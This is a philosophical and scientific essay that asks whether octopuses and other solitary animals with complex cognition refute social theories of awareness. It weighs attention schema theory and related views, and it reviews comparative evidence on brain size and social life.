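# Solitary animals with complex cognition as a test of social theories of awareness

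## The argument from solitary animals and the terms it uses

The argument from solitary animals is an objection to theories that connect conscious experience with social life. According to some of these theories, animals first came to feel and perceive because this helped them deal with one another. According to others, an animal has experiences only by applying to itself mental abilities for understanding others. Octopuses meet mainly to mate, fight or eat one another, and they get no parental care after hatching. Yet they can unscrew jars to reach food and learn their way through simple mazes, and they may well feel. The Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, a 2012 statement by scientists, listed them among the animals with nervous systems complex enough to support experience. If octopuses do have experiences, it seems that experience does not require social life.

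Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are coleoid cephalopods, molluscs that have lost the outer shell or carry its remains inside the body. According to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2017), in *The Mind of an Octopus*, their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived about 600 million years ago and was probably a flattened, wormlike creature without much of a brain. Large brains therefore evolved separately in cephalopods and vertebrates. A common octopus has about 500 million neurons, close to the range of dogs, with nearly twice as many in the arms as in the central brain. Coleoids typically live six months to two years and usually have a single breeding period at the end of life, according to *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019). Some squid swim in large anonymous schools, while octopuses seem to have only sporadic contact with one another. Cannibalism is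 common enough that several species have evolved mating positions and tactics that lower the risk.

Biologists mostly treat these animals as a puzzle about intelligence. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, call them a paradox for theories that large brains evolved to manage social relationships. The argument here is about awareness, and a result about brain size does not apply to it without further steps.

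### Awareness, attention and solitude

Awareness here means subjective experience: there is something it is like for the animal to see the crab or feel the pinch. The theories in dispute are about this basic feeling and perceiving. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, use "conscious" in the same way. They distinguish consciousness in this sense from the more demanding ability to recognise oneself as the subject of a stream of experiences, distinct from other such subjects, which they describe as mindreading turned inward. If "awareness" meant that ability, a theory that made it depend on understanding other minds would be close to true by definition, and no octopus could count against it.

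*Why Build a Robot With Artificial Consciousness?*, a dialogue on machine consciousness, attributes a weaker notion, objective awareness, to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. A machine is objectively aware of an object when it has access to sensory information about the object and processes it. An automatic door is objectively aware of a visitor because this information guides what it does, though nobody supposes that the door feels anything.

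Attention is the boosting of some signals over others, so that they get more processing and more influence on behaviour. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, describe it as a competition among signals for the brain's limited computing resources. Attention does not guarantee awareness. People can direct attention to a visual stimulus while reporting that they see nothing, though Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, cites experiments in which their control of attention is then less stable. (His theory, as its name suggests, traces people's claims to be aware to a simplified internal model of attention.)

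A solitary animal lives mostly alone, without stable groups, pair bonds or parental care beyond the eggs. Solitariness is a matter of degree. Andrews and Miller (2025), in *The social origins of consciousness*, suggest that many supposedly solitary animals are social in a looser way, and cite the octopuses of Jervis Bay in Australia, which gather opportunistically. Amodio and colleagues mention an octopus species in which observers have seen mated partners share dens and food. Schooling squid present the opposite difficulty, since they live in groups but, as far as anyone knows, have no relationships.

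### Three claims about the social character of awareness

"Awareness is social" can mean at least three things, and a solitary animal bears on each of them differently.

- **The origin claim:** awareness first evolved because it helped animals deal with other members of their species.
- **The function claim:** what awareness does for its possessor now is mainly social.
- **The requirement claim:** nothing can be aware unless it models other minds, or descends from animals that did.

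One can accept the origin claim and reject the requirement claim, as Andrews and Miller explicitly do. On their account, feelings first became useful in the Cambrian, about 530 million years ago, when animals with muscles and nervous systems began to behave flexibly and so became hard for their neighbours to predict. Animals that felt bad when separated from the group had a reason to watch the others and stay close. But Andrews and Miller deny that consciousness requires sociality. They also deny that a truly asocial living species would have to lose consciousness, because evolution could have put it to other uses in the meantime (biologists call this exaptation). An aware, solitary octopus alive today is therefore consistent with their account.

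Suppose that some octopus species is aware, and that nothing in its life or ancestry ever called for modelling other minds. The requirement claim is then false, because it covers everything that is aware and one exception refutes it.

The origin claim also fails if it means that awareness, wherever it evolved, did so to help animals understand their fellows. It can still hold for the line that led to humans, because octopuses and humans may have evolved awareness separately. If Godfrey-Smith is right that their common ancestor lived 600 million years ago, and awareness arose in the Cambrian, as Andrews and Miller propose, then the two lines had already split and awareness arose at least twice. Social pressures could have produced it both times or only once.

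The remaining claim, about function, fails for the octopus, because its awareness has either a non-social function or none. Human awareness might still serve mainly social purposes, so even a perfect counterexample would leave open much of what social theorists of human consciousness care about, including the idea that humans became aware through dealing with each other.

### The two premises

To get as far as refuting the requirement claim, the argument needs two premises about some particular animal.

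- **Premise A:** the animal is aware.
- **Premise B:** neither its life nor its ancestry called for modelling other minds.

Premise B requires more than a solitary way of life. Under the requirement claim, any descendant of animals that modelled other minds can be aware, so a solitary mammal with group-living ancestors does not satisfy B. Coleoids look like better candidates because their line separated from the vertebrates so early, but this does not show that their own ancestors were solitary. Andrews and Miller cite fossils of animals living in groups before the Cambrian, and trilobites that lined up with one another, as signs that group living is very old.

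Whether such ancestors would make B false depends on how much "modelling other minds" involves. Keeping pace with a neighbour might require only a cue and a learned expectation. Andrews and Miller resist the idea that true sociality needs a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others. If the ancestors of octopuses coordinated their movements in groups without representing each other's mental states, B would be true, and an aware octopus would refute the requirement claim. It would not refute Andrews and Miller's version of the origin claim, which requires only coordination.

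The requirement claim is about other minds, and a predator such as a barracuda has one, or at least has attention worth tracking. Godfrey-Smith reports an impression, which the octopus biologist David Scheel shares, that captive octopuses time their escapes for when nobody is watching. If octopuses do represent where a watcher's attention is, B is false for them even if they never meet another octopus. Amodio and colleagues mention the view that dealing with predators and prey can be as demanding as competing with group members, since in both cases the other party pursues its own gain. Counting these interactions would preserve the requirement claim but make it less social. It would not help the origin claim, because a barracuda is not a member of the octopus's species.

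### Why clever behaviour does not establish awareness

Arguing for premise A from what octopuses can do requires two inferences, one from behaviour to cognition and one from cognition to awareness, and each needs justification.

Amodio and colleagues warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour. Their best example is the veined octopus, which carries pairs of coconut shells across the sea floor and later assembles them into a shelter. The octopus may be planning, or it may carry the shells because it has come to associate them with a good outcome, such as a failed attack. Only controlled experiments could separate the two explanations.

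Even if the experiments support planning, evidence from humans shows why we can't assume that an animal that plans also has experiences. People with blindsight, a condition that follows damage to the visual part of the brain, report seeing nothing in some region of the visual field, yet they use visual information from that region to guide their actions. *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine* lists similar dissociations, including patients with visual neglect, who appear unaware of one side of space but can still identify objects there. In the terms above, these people have objective awareness without awareness.

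The finding does not depend on speech either. Birch and colleagues describe monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex that had learned to signal whether a stimulus was present. The monkeys signalled "absent" for stimuli in the affected region of their visual field, but used information about those stimuli when the task forced them to choose between options. Graziano makes the point with ordinary computers, which store and retrieve memories and make decisions without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing any of it.

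Cognition is still relevant, because some kinds of learning do seem to go with awareness in humans. When a tone precedes a puff of air to the eye by about a second, for instance, there is evidence that people learn the connection only if they consciously experience both events and the interval between them. Birch and colleagues regard the same learning in an animal as some, but not conclusive, evidence of conscious perception. The inference applies a correlation found in humans to other animals, and an octopus brain is about as different from a human brain as a large brain gets. Tests of this sort can raise the probability of A, but people will reasonably disagree about how much.

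A theorist can accept that octopuses are as intelligent as their admirers claim and still reject A. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, according to Oxford University Press's description of his book *Sentience*, concludes that only mammals and birds have phenomenal consciousness (another term for awareness) and that octopuses, though intelligent, are "unfeeling zombies". Humphrey is also known for pioneering work on social intelligence, but his rejection of A need not come from a social theory of awareness. In *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?*, he gives body temperature a crucial role, and octopuses would be cold-blooded even if they were social.

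### How strong the argument can be

Since both premises are uncertain, the argument cannot simply refute the requirement claim. It can put a ceiling on how probable the claim is. Call the requirement claim R. If A and B are both true of some animal, R is false, so R and "A and B" exclude each other and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1:

P(R) ≤ 1 − P(A and B)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the probability that octopuses are aware (A) is 0.6, and the probability that neither their lives nor their ancestry called for modelling other minds (B) is 0.7. If A and B are independent, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the probability of R is at most 0.58. It could be far lower for reasons unrelated to octopuses.

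Independence is a strong assumption here. An observer might think that an octopus that slips away whenever its keeper looks elsewhere is more likely to be aware and more likely to be modelling a mind, in which case the same observation raises the probability of A and lowers that of B. If the probability of B given that octopuses are aware were only 0.5, the joint probability would drop to 0.30 and the ceiling would rise to 0.70. With A at 0.6 and B at 0.7, the ceiling must lie between 0.40 and 0.70, however A and B depend on each other. Further species can lower the ceiling, since one good counterexample from any species is enough, but they help less than their number suggests if the same doubts about detecting awareness apply to all of them.

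The argument has a serious limitation, because somebody who is already 90 percent confident in R cannot consistently accept the figure of 0.42. They must give a probability of at most 0.1 to A and B both being true of octopuses, so on hearing that octopuses are aware and have no history of modelling minds, they will reply that one of these claims is probably wrong. The inequality shows that the two sets of opinions are inconsistent, but not which should be revised.

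Evidence can still shift such a person's view. Suppose they give R a probability of 0.9 and think that, if R is false, there is an even chance that octopuses satisfy both premises. Their probability for A and B together is then 0.05. By Bayes' rule, a finding that is ten times as probable if both premises hold as it is otherwise would lower their probability for R from 0.9 to about 0.62. The numbers are again invented, but the argument does require believers and disbelievers in R to agree roughly on how strongly the finding favours the two premises.

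The evidence for A and for B must therefore be assessable without first deciding about R. A test that counts an animal as aware only if it passes a mindreading task has R built into it, and solitary animals will tend to fail for that reason alone. The opposite mistake is to assume that any sufficiently clever animal must be aware, which settles the question against R before anyone has examined the evidence from octopuses. Humphrey's doubt about A is legitimate in this respect because it is based on warm-bloodedness rather than social life. Likewise, for B, inferring that the ancestors of octopuses must have modelled other minds because octopuses are aware would assume R. Fossils of animals that lived in groups avoid this problem, because researchers can date and interpret them without any view about what awareness requires.

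## What the social theories predict for an animal that lives alone

Few proponents of social theories of awareness have written about octopuses, so their predictions have to be inferred from the mechanisms they propose. Attention schema theory needs the most care because Graziano and his colleagues, who proposed it, have changed what they emphasise. An aware, solitary octopus would seem to contradict their early account but would fit their later one.

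### How an attention schema would work

The brain controls movement using a rough internal model of the body, called the body schema. The model tracks the shape and position of an arm but contains nothing about tendons or blood vessels. It can also be wrong, and some people still feel an arm after an amputation because their body schema still includes one. Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, proposes that the brain models its own attention in much the same way. This attention schema would track what the brain is attending to, how attention is likely to shift next, and how it is likely to affect memory and behaviour. It would leave out neurons and competing signals.

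Suppose a woman is attending to an apple and somebody asks her about it. She can report only what the models in her brain contain. Her model of the apple lets her report that it is red and round. Her model of attention represents something in her that has taken hold of the apple but includes no physical detail about it, so she reports that she experiences the apple and that the experience is not physical. Graziano thinks this explains why people are so sure they are aware, and he thinks no further, intangible feeling remains for science to explain.

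Octopuses make no such reports. At most, a researcher could find awareness-like modelling in an octopus, meaning an internal model of its own attention or perceptual state, whether or not any experience goes with the model. For Graziano, a rich enough model would show that the animal is aware. Anyone who thinks that experience is something more than the model would still need an argument for premise A, the claim that the animal is aware.

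### The 2011 version

Graziano and Kastner (2011) set out an early version of the theory in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, starting with how we perceive other people. In their example, Abel watches Bill look at a coffee cup. Bill's brain is boosting the signals from the cup. Abel can't observe this, but his brain builds a simple model in which awareness comes from Bill and is directed at the cup. The model is useful because people mostly act on what they are attending to. Abel can apply the same machinery to himself and conclude that he is aware of the cup. Graziano and Kastner call awareness a construct of this social machinery, whose main role is to model other people's minds. They place much of the machinery in two neighbouring parts of the cortex, the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) and the superior temporal sulcus.

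This seems to be the requirement claim, because if awareness is a product of the machinery for perceiving others, an animal without that machinery has no awareness, and an animal that lives alone has little use for it. But Graziano and Kastner never draw this conclusion. They were writing about humans, and they explicitly made no assumption about whether the perception of others or of oneself came first. They thought the two presumably evolved together. They also remark that a person is never outside a social context, because he is always with himself. In that sense of "social", no animal is solitary, so the octopus could not be evidence against the theory.

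Ten commentaries appeared with the article, and two of them discuss which animals are conscious. Neither mentions octopuses. The psychologist Bruce Bridgeman argued that if consciousness has a social origin, other animals that can predict what members of their species will do by inferring their moods and motives should also have some form of it. He did not discuss animals that have never done this. But he thought that consciousness, once it existed, took on functions unrelated to other minds. His evidence was an experiment in which people briefly saw a word and then had to complete its first letters with a different word. When they saw the word for a quarter of a second, they usually succeeded. When they saw it for about 50 milliseconds, they often could not report it, and they completed the letters with it more often than chance would predict, despite the instructions. Bridgeman concluded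 that consciousness allows plans to override responses prompted by the environment.

Bridgeman also compared consciousness with the eyes of cave fish, which disappear over many generations in the dark because selection no longer maintains them. Together, his two points suggest that a lineage that gave up social life would keep its awareness as long as planning remained useful. Andrews and Miller similarly allow that consciousness could have acquired other uses through evolution. Bridgeman therefore makes the origin claim but not the function claim, so octopuses are a counterexample only if their ancestors were never social either.

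The neuroscientist David Leopold pointed out that mammals and birds range from solitary to highly gregarious species, and asked whether animals without the human social circuits have a fundamentally different form of consciousness. He could say little about the answer because sheep were the only mammals outside the primates whose cortical mechanisms of social perception had been studied. Sheep have neurons that respond selectively to faces.

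Graziano and Kastner, in their reply to Leopold, attributed awareness to more animals than the article had suggested. They agreed that few species have a full theory of mind, but said that awareness depends only on modelling attention, so that "any animal that maintains a perceptual model of its own attentional state is aware". An octopus could meet this condition without modelling any other animal. The reply is consistent with the article if "social machinery" means the circuits that happen to model attention in humans. But then "social" describes where awareness is found in the human brain, and there is no longer any reason to expect that a solitary animal lacks it.

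In another commentary, the philosophers Peter Carruthers and Vincent Picciuto anticipated the theory's later direction. They objected that top-down attention, which an animal directs itself rather than having it drawn by a sudden flash, is presumably much more basic than social cognition and existed long before social cognition evolved.

### Control first, other minds later

In *Speculations on the Evolution of Awareness* (2014), Graziano proposed an evolutionary sequence for the theory that starts with signals inside a single animal. About half a billion years ago, nervous systems evolved the ability to boost some signals at the expense of others. The crab's eye does this when it sharpens the borders between light and dark, but the hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish, apparently does not do it at all. Between roughly 550 and 350 million years ago, some animals evolved top-down control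 of this process. A model of attention evolved to help with the control, since a controller generally works better with a model of what it controls. Animals only later used the model to work out what others were attending to. Graziano found this last step hard to date. He suggested that the ability expanded greatly with the first primates, about 65 million years ago, but allowed that it might have emerged much earlier.

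Graziano and Webb (2017), in *From Sponge to Human*, expect at least a simple attention schema in any nervous system that can control attention, but they add a qualification that matters for octopuses, which is that not every attention schema amounts to awareness. In fish and frogs, the optic tectum in the midbrain turns the eyes, head and body towards whatever stands out. A model of this kind of attention would cover little beyond those movements, and Graziano and Webb regard it as an evolutionary precursor of conscious experience. The mammalian cortex can also direct attention without any movement, including to memories and thoughts. A model of that would contain something most people would recognise as experience. They speculate that birds, reptiles and mammals have such a model, and their criterion does not depend on whether an animal lives with others.

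They do think tracking the attention of others is useful, but their first example is a zebra that needs to know whether a lion has noticed it. If primates, dogs and crows all inherited this ability from a common ancestor, it is at least 350 million years old. A solitary animal with predators also needs to know whether it has been noticed, so even an octopus that never meets another octopus might have come to apply its attention schema to other animals. On the later version of the theory, this would be an extra use of a model the octopus already had.

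The new order of functions was well established by 2019. *Attributing Awareness to Others* (Graziano, 2019) lists the control of attention as the schema's first proposed function and the prediction of other people's behaviour as its second, even though the article is about prediction. In 2022 Graziano wrote that many mammals, birds and reptiles probably have, to some degree, complex control of attention and a schema to help with it, and that the ability to model the attention of others evolved later in at least some mammals and birds. He added that a similar mechanism might have evolved independently in octopuses, "but the evidence is not yet clear". It would have to be independent, because the octopus and vertebrate lines separated before vertebrates evolved their central control of attention.

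Graziano also writes in the 2022 article that he and his colleagues originally intended the attention schema to explain how people and other primates control attention so skilfully, not to explain consciousness. The 2011 article gives a different impression. In it, Graziano and Kastner present a hypothesis about consciousness and assign the control of attention and the representation of attention to separate brain networks. But they suggested in the reply to their commentators that awareness may help to guide attention, so the later version develops an existing idea and changes the emphasis.

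The move makes a large difference to the argument from solitary animals. If the later version is right, an octopus with sufficiently rich control of its own attention should have an attention schema, and should therefore be aware in Graziano's sense, even if neither it nor its ancestors ever modelled another mind. This contradicts the requirement claim. It also contradicts the origin claim, because in this version awareness evolved for control. The function claim is at best half true of humans, who use the schema both to control their own attention and to model other minds. The prediction applies only to an octopus with that kind of control, so finding that its attention was simple, like a frog's, would not count against the theory. An animal that controlled its attention flexibly without any internal model of it would be a serious problem for the theory, whether or not it lived alone.

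### The human evidence for a shared mechanism

In both versions of the theory, people use overlapping brain mechanisms to model their own attention and that of others. In 2011 the main evidence for this was neglect of one side of space. The most severe cases tend to follow damage to the right TPJ, which is also active when people think about the beliefs of others. Other researchers associate neglect more with damage to the parietal lobe. Graziano and Kastner suggested that the disagreement comes partly from the tests. Patients asked to cross out short lines scattered over a page miss the lines they are unaware of, whereas patients asked to mark the middle of one long line are aware of it throughout and may only show a bias to one side.

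Carruthers and Picciuto argued that damage to only the social contribution to awareness would not produce neglect, because attention would carry on as before. The patient would still perceive things on the affected side unconsciously, and could act on them and even report them if the answer had to be quick. But the patient would lose the ability to contrast how things are with how they seem. Graziano and Kastner replied that this treats awareness as a by-product with no effects of its own. In their theory, attention and the model of attention reinforce each other, so losing the model should severely impair attention too. The reply is consistent, but it makes neglect weaker evidence for the theory, because damage to attention alone would look much the same. Graziano and Kastner also proposed a sharper test of whether patients who neglect one side of space are worse at noticing that somebody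 else is attending to that side.

An experiment by Kelly and colleagues (2014) comes closer to testing the overlap directly. As Graziano and Webb summarise it, the researchers found that a subregion towards the top and back of the TPJ takes part in attributing awareness to other people. When they disrupted this subregion, participants also became less aware of briefly presented stimuli. Disrupting other parts of the TPJ did not affect detection, so a general effect of interfering with the TPJ is an unlikely explanation. An effect on attention is more plausible, since people who attend less to a faint or brief stimulus also detect it less often.

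The evidence from brain imaging is less clear. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used a high-resolution method because they suspected that an earlier finding of a single common region came from blurred images. Graziano and Kastner describe the result as overlapping areas of activity with separate peaks. They replied that related functions tend to be close together in the cortex, so even two neighbouring regions would suggest a connection. They may be right, but two regions can be connected without sharing a mechanism.

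Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, scanned people while they read stories in which either they or somebody else attended to an object. In some stories the character chose to attend, and in others the object drew their attention. From patterns of activity in the left TPJ, the researchers could tell which kind of attention the story described and whether it was the reader's or another person's. So this region seems to carry information about attention itself, beyond the direction of somebody's gaze. But the participants were reading about their own attention, which is rather different from controlling it.

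A 2016 imaging study also associated visual awareness with networks that overlap the TPJ. Morales and colleagues objected that attention had not been equal in the aware and unaware conditions. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, Graziano (2018) agreed that attention behaves differently without awareness. But he argued that researchers can still roughly equate the level of attention across the two conditions, and that a remaining imbalance probably does not explain the results.

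The claim about control has separate support. Webb and colleagues, in an experiment that Graziano and Webb describe, measured how attention behaves when people are unaware of the thing that attracts it. A small dot appeared on the left or right of a screen, followed by a test stimulus on the same side or the other. People respond faster when the test stimulus appears where the dot was, because the dot has already drawn their attention there. The measure of attention was therefore a difference in average response times:

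attention to the dot = time when the sides differ − time when the sides match

Between the dot and the test stimulus, the researchers showed two rings, one around the dot's position and one at the corresponding place on the other side. Participants reported not seeing the dot when the rings appeared 50 milliseconds after its onset, but they saw it when the interval was 100 milliseconds. The dot drew attention in both cases. When participants saw the dot, their attention to it declined gradually over about the first 600 milliseconds. When they did not see it, their attention peaked and then dropped. It was significantly higher than attention to the seen dot at 270 milliseconds, and lower by 590 milliseconds.

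One would expect this instability if awareness, or something closely tied to it, helps to keep attention steady. But the timing of the rings differed between the two conditions, and a longer interval also gives the visual system more time to process the dot before the rings interfere. It is not obvious why a weaker signal would attract more attention at 270 milliseconds, so I doubt that the difference in processing time is the whole explanation. Other experiments that Graziano reviews also support a link between awareness and the control of attention. Without awareness of a stimulus, people failed to sustain attention on it when it was relevant, to suppress attention to it when it was a distraction, or to learn to shift attention away from it in a particular direction.

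These findings cannot settle which use of the attention schema evolved first. Kelly and colleagues found an overlap in living humans, which would be the same whether our ancestors first modelled their own attention, first modelled the attention of others, or acquired both abilities together. Brains often reuse old mechanisms for new purposes. Graziano gives the example of experiments in which people who look at a face staring at an object generate a motion signal from the face to the object, too faint for them to notice. The signal disappears if the face is blindfolded. It also activates an area of the visual cortex that processes motion, but nobody would infer from this that the perception of motion evolved for social purposes. The experiment with the dots has the same limitation. If awareness helps people to control attention today, it may have evolved for that reason or acquired that function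 later.

Evidence from child development does not settle the question either. Two other commentators on the 2011 article, Michiel van Elk and Olaf Blanke, pointed out that infants show awareness of their own bodies within the first few months, while theory of mind emerges gradually from the fourth year. They took this as evidence against the primacy of social perception. But the 2011 theory requires only the ability to track what others attend to, which is much easier than understanding their beliefs, and abilities need not appear in a child in the order in which they evolved. Animals that have one ability without the other would provide better evidence, so solitary species are interesting even to someone who accepts all the human results.

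### Introspection, selfhood and knowledge of one's own mind

Nicholas Humphrey's early social theory, which Graziano and Kastner trace to his book *Consciousness Regained* (1983), holds that introspection evolved because it helps an animal understand its fellows. An animal that knows from its own experience that hunger goes with a readiness to fight can anticipate what a hungry rival will do. This is a kind of simulation, and Graziano and Kastner raise two difficulties for simulation in general. The animal has to form some idea of the other's state before it can simulate it, and if it uses the same mechanism for its own feelings and the other's, it needs a way to tell them apart.

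Humphrey's theory makes an origin claim and a function claim, both about introspection. An animal must already feel hunger before it can use that feeling to understand a rival. On this theory, a solitary octopus would have had no reason to evolve introspection, but it might still feel things without being able to examine what it feels. Humphrey's later denial that octopuses feel anything rests on different grounds. Evidence that an octopus introspects would damage the theory if its ancestors had no need to understand other minds either.

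The psychologist Wolfgang Prinz proposes the reverse order in *Modeling self on others* (2017). According to his import theory, people first come to see others as having minds and then apply the same understanding to themselves. Unlike Humphrey's claim, this one concerns what happens within a single life. A young octopus has hardly any others to model itself on, so if it nevertheless had a sense of itself as a subject, that would be awkward for Prinz's theory even if its distant ancestors had lived in groups.

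An octopus that feels but has no sense of self may also be a problem for Prinz's theory, depending on how much the theory covers. The subtitle of his article mentions subjectivity as well as selfhood. If subjectivity includes any experience at all, the theory implies that awareness requires social life, which is a claim rather vulnerable to counterexamples. But importing the idea of happiness from other people explains at most how someone comes to classify their own state as happiness. Graziano and Kastner mention a similar worry about social theories in general, that self-knowledge does not easily explain how people become conscious of colours and sounds. It seems more charitable to read import theory as a theory of the self, in which case an octopus that feels a pinch without any notion of who is feeling it is no objection.

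Carruthers defends a related view about thoughts in *How we know our own minds* (2009), where he argues that self-knowledge is mindreading turned inward. People find out what they believe or intend by interpreting themselves, using the same ability they use to interpret others. On this view self-knowledge requires mindreading, so an animal that cannot read minds does not know its own thoughts. The view leaves open whether such an animal has thoughts or feels pain, so an octopus that feels but does not reflect would not refute it. Refuting it would take an octopus that represents its own beliefs as beliefs, which is hard to demonstrate. For instance, an animal might hesitate when it is likely to make a mistake simply because its evidence is weak.

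However, Carruthers went further in a 2011 commentary with Picciuto. They were sympathetic to the thesis that awareness itself arises when self-directed social perception adds a concept of awareness to what the brain perceives. Their account of what brain damage should do implies that an animal that never had the social machinery would perceive a crab, attend to it and catch it, all without awareness. This is a very clear version of the requirement claim, and an aware octopus with no history of modelling minds would refute it. Watching an octopus hunt would not help to decide whether it is aware, because the account predicts that it would hunt equally well either way.

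The neuroscientist Chris Frith, who also commented on the 2011 article, defended the function claim. He argued that the fundamental function of consciousness is social, because conscious experience is the only product of the brain's processing that people can share. He cited evidence that two people who share their experiences can perceive more accurately than the better of the two can alone. An octopus has nobody to share experiences with, but Frith could accept that it is aware and still maintain his claim about humans.

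In the table, a solitary animal is one that satisfies premise B, so neither its own life nor its ancestors' lives required modelling other minds.

| Theory | Proposed mechanism | Claim | Prediction for a solitary animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graziano and Kastner, article | Social perception applied to oneself | Reads like the requirement claim | Probably not aware |
| Graziano and Kastner, reply | A perceptual model of one's own attention | None of the three | Aware if it has such a model |
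| Graziano, from 2014 | An attention schema that evolved for control | None of the three | Aware if its control of attention is rich enough |
| Bridgeman | Inferring the moods and motives of others, with planning as a later use | Origin | Not aware, unless awareness can also evolve in other ways |
| Frith | Sharing experiences with others | Function | No social use for awareness; may still have it |
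| Humphrey, early theory | Introspection as a guide to other minds | Origin and function, for introspection | No introspection; may feel |
| Prinz | Selfhood imported from others | Requirement, for selfhood | No self; may feel, on the narrower reading |
| Carruthers | Mindreading turned inward | Requirement, for self-knowledge | Does not know its own thoughts; may feel |
| Carruthers and Picciuto | Social perception adds a concept of awareness to perception | Requirement | Perceives and acts without awareness |

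## Brain size and social life compared across species

According to the social brain hypothesis, large brains evolved to manage complex social relationships. The idea came from research on primates. Alison Jolly argued in 1966 that social life had made them intelligent, and Nicholas Humphrey did the same in 1976. Robin Dunbar later drew attention to a correlation between group size and brain size in monkeys and apes. Any such hypothesis has to explain why a large brain is worth the energy it uses. In a letter to the science review Inference (2021), Theiss Bendixen, Jennifer Mather and Michael Muthukrishna note that muscle needs less than 5 percent of the energy that the same amount of brain tissue does. The social explanation is that animals in larger groups have more companions to track and more rivals to outwit.

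The correlation between brain size and group size did not hold up well outside the primates, so biologists broadened the hypothesis to cover pair bonds, parenting and other aspects of social life. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, object that its name now covers several different mechanisms. They count four in the formal models: an arms race between deception and cooperation, coordination within a group, cooperation against rival groups and environmental challenges, and learning how to compete for mates. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, and it isn't clear that all of them require an animal to model another mind.

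### From brain size to awareness

The social brain hypothesis is about brain size, not awareness, and the social theories of awareness are not based on brain size. Carruthers and Picciuto, for example, derive awareness from a particular use of social perception, and a brain's volume does not show whether it has the machinery for that, or a model of attention. Someone could still use the hypothesis to defend the requirement claim, by arguing that only animals with large brains are aware and that large brains evolve only in social animals. A solitary animal with a large brain would refute the second premise.

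Brain size is even less relevant to the origin claim, because Andrews and Miller place the first feelings in the Cambrian, long before the ancestors of today's octopuses lost their shells. Finding out why some octopuses and squid now have larger brains than others would reveal little about events that old.

Comparisons of brain size are more useful for premise B, the claim that nothing in an animal's life or ancestry called for modelling other minds. If social life had driven the growth of cephalopod brains, their ancestors would probably have had demanding relationships, and B would be hard to maintain. Evidence that social life had no such role removes this objection but does not establish B, because an animal can model other minds without needing a larger brain than its relatives.

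### How biologists compare related species

Suppose that 30 species of squid form schools and have small brains, while 20 species of octopus live alone and have large ones. If all the squid inherited both traits from one ancestor, and all the octopuses from another, these species are not 50 separate pieces of evidence against the social brain hypothesis, because schooling and small brains may have come together only once, perhaps by chance. Body size also complicates the comparison, because large animals tend to have large brains whatever their habits.

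A phylogenetically controlled comparison deals with both problems. Researchers build a family tree of the species, usually from genetic data, and then fit an equation of roughly this form:

brain size = baseline + b × body size + c × sociality + shared ancestry + remainder

Each species has its own ancestry term, but the equation makes these terms similar for species that separated recently, so a resemblance between close relatives counts for less as evidence. The coefficient c is how much larger brains are in social species than in solitary species of the same body size, after allowing for ancestry. The social brain hypothesis predicts a positive c. Even a clearly positive c would not show that social life caused larger brains, since animals with large brains might be better at living in groups.

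### Mixed results from other animals

The broadest support for a social explanation comes from a meta-analysis by Speechley and colleagues (2024). According to Basava and colleagues' summary, sociality and cognition were positively related in comparisons between species, comparisons within species and studies of development. The effect did not differ significantly between primates and other animals, or between measures of cognition. However, the great majority of the studies were of mammals and birds, and the only invertebrates were insects, so the result may not apply to octopuses.

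*Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* (Ma, Bose and colleagues, 2025) compares two wild populations of one species, which avoids many of the problems of comparing different species. *Neolamprologus brevis* is a small fish that shelters in empty snail shells in Lake Tanganyika. At one site the shells are densely packed, and fish had almost six neighbours on average within half a metre. At the other, 14 kilometres away, the shells are typically more than ten metres apart. The researchers filmed 17 fish and found that those at the crowded site interacted nearly seven times as often, while feeding rates at the two sites were about the same. They also measured the brains of 43 other fish. At average body weight, fish from the crowded site had brains about 17 percent larger. Their telencephalon, a region involved in social decisions, was also larger relative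 to the rest of the brain.

The equal feeding rates make it less likely that the crowded fish simply had more energy available for their brains. But the study compared only two populations, so any other difference between the sites could be responsible, including the number of predators, which the researchers did not measure. Fish brains also respond strongly to experience, so the brain difference may have developed within individual lifetimes. The less social fish were also hardly solitary, since seven of the eight on film lived in breeding pairs.

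In comparisons between species, even among primates, ecology often predicts brain size better than social life does. Basava and colleagues describe another study, by DeCasien and colleagues (2017), which found that eating fruit predicted a primate's brain size better than group size did. A fruit diet supplies a lot of energy and requires spatial memory, so it could both fuel a large brain and make one useful. Ma and colleagues report that a comparison of 1,886 bird species found that foraging and the way chicks develop predicted brain size better than sociality did.

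The kind of relationships animals have may matter more than the number. Among birds, species that live in groups of 5 to 30 seem to have larger brains for their body size than solitary species or those in big flocks. Whales and dolphins show a similar pattern, with the largest brains in mid-sized groups. Social insects differ because their colonies divide up the work, so an individual may need to know less. O'Donnell and colleagues (2015) reported that when wasps became social, their mushroom bodies, brain centres important for learning and memory, became smaller.

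Brain size matters here mainly as a rough guide to cognition, which some researchers have tested directly. Benson-Amram and colleagues (2016) gave puzzle boxes to carnivores and found that brain size predicted success. An analysis that included fossil carnivores suggests that the apparent link between sociality and brain size in carnivores comes from the dog family alone. If both results are right, carnivores can evolve brains that are good at solving such problems without becoming more social.

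MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested self-control in 36 species of mammals and birds. Absolute brain size predicted performance, but brain size relative to body size was only weakly linked to it, and group size was not linked to it. The group size result counts against the social brain hypothesis, but the relative brain size result is also a problem for the hypothesis's critics. Most comparisons of brain size correct for body size, and if the corrected figure is a poor guide to what animals can do, its correlation with diet or habitat may not be strong evidence about cognition either.

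### A model in which solitary animals evolve large brains

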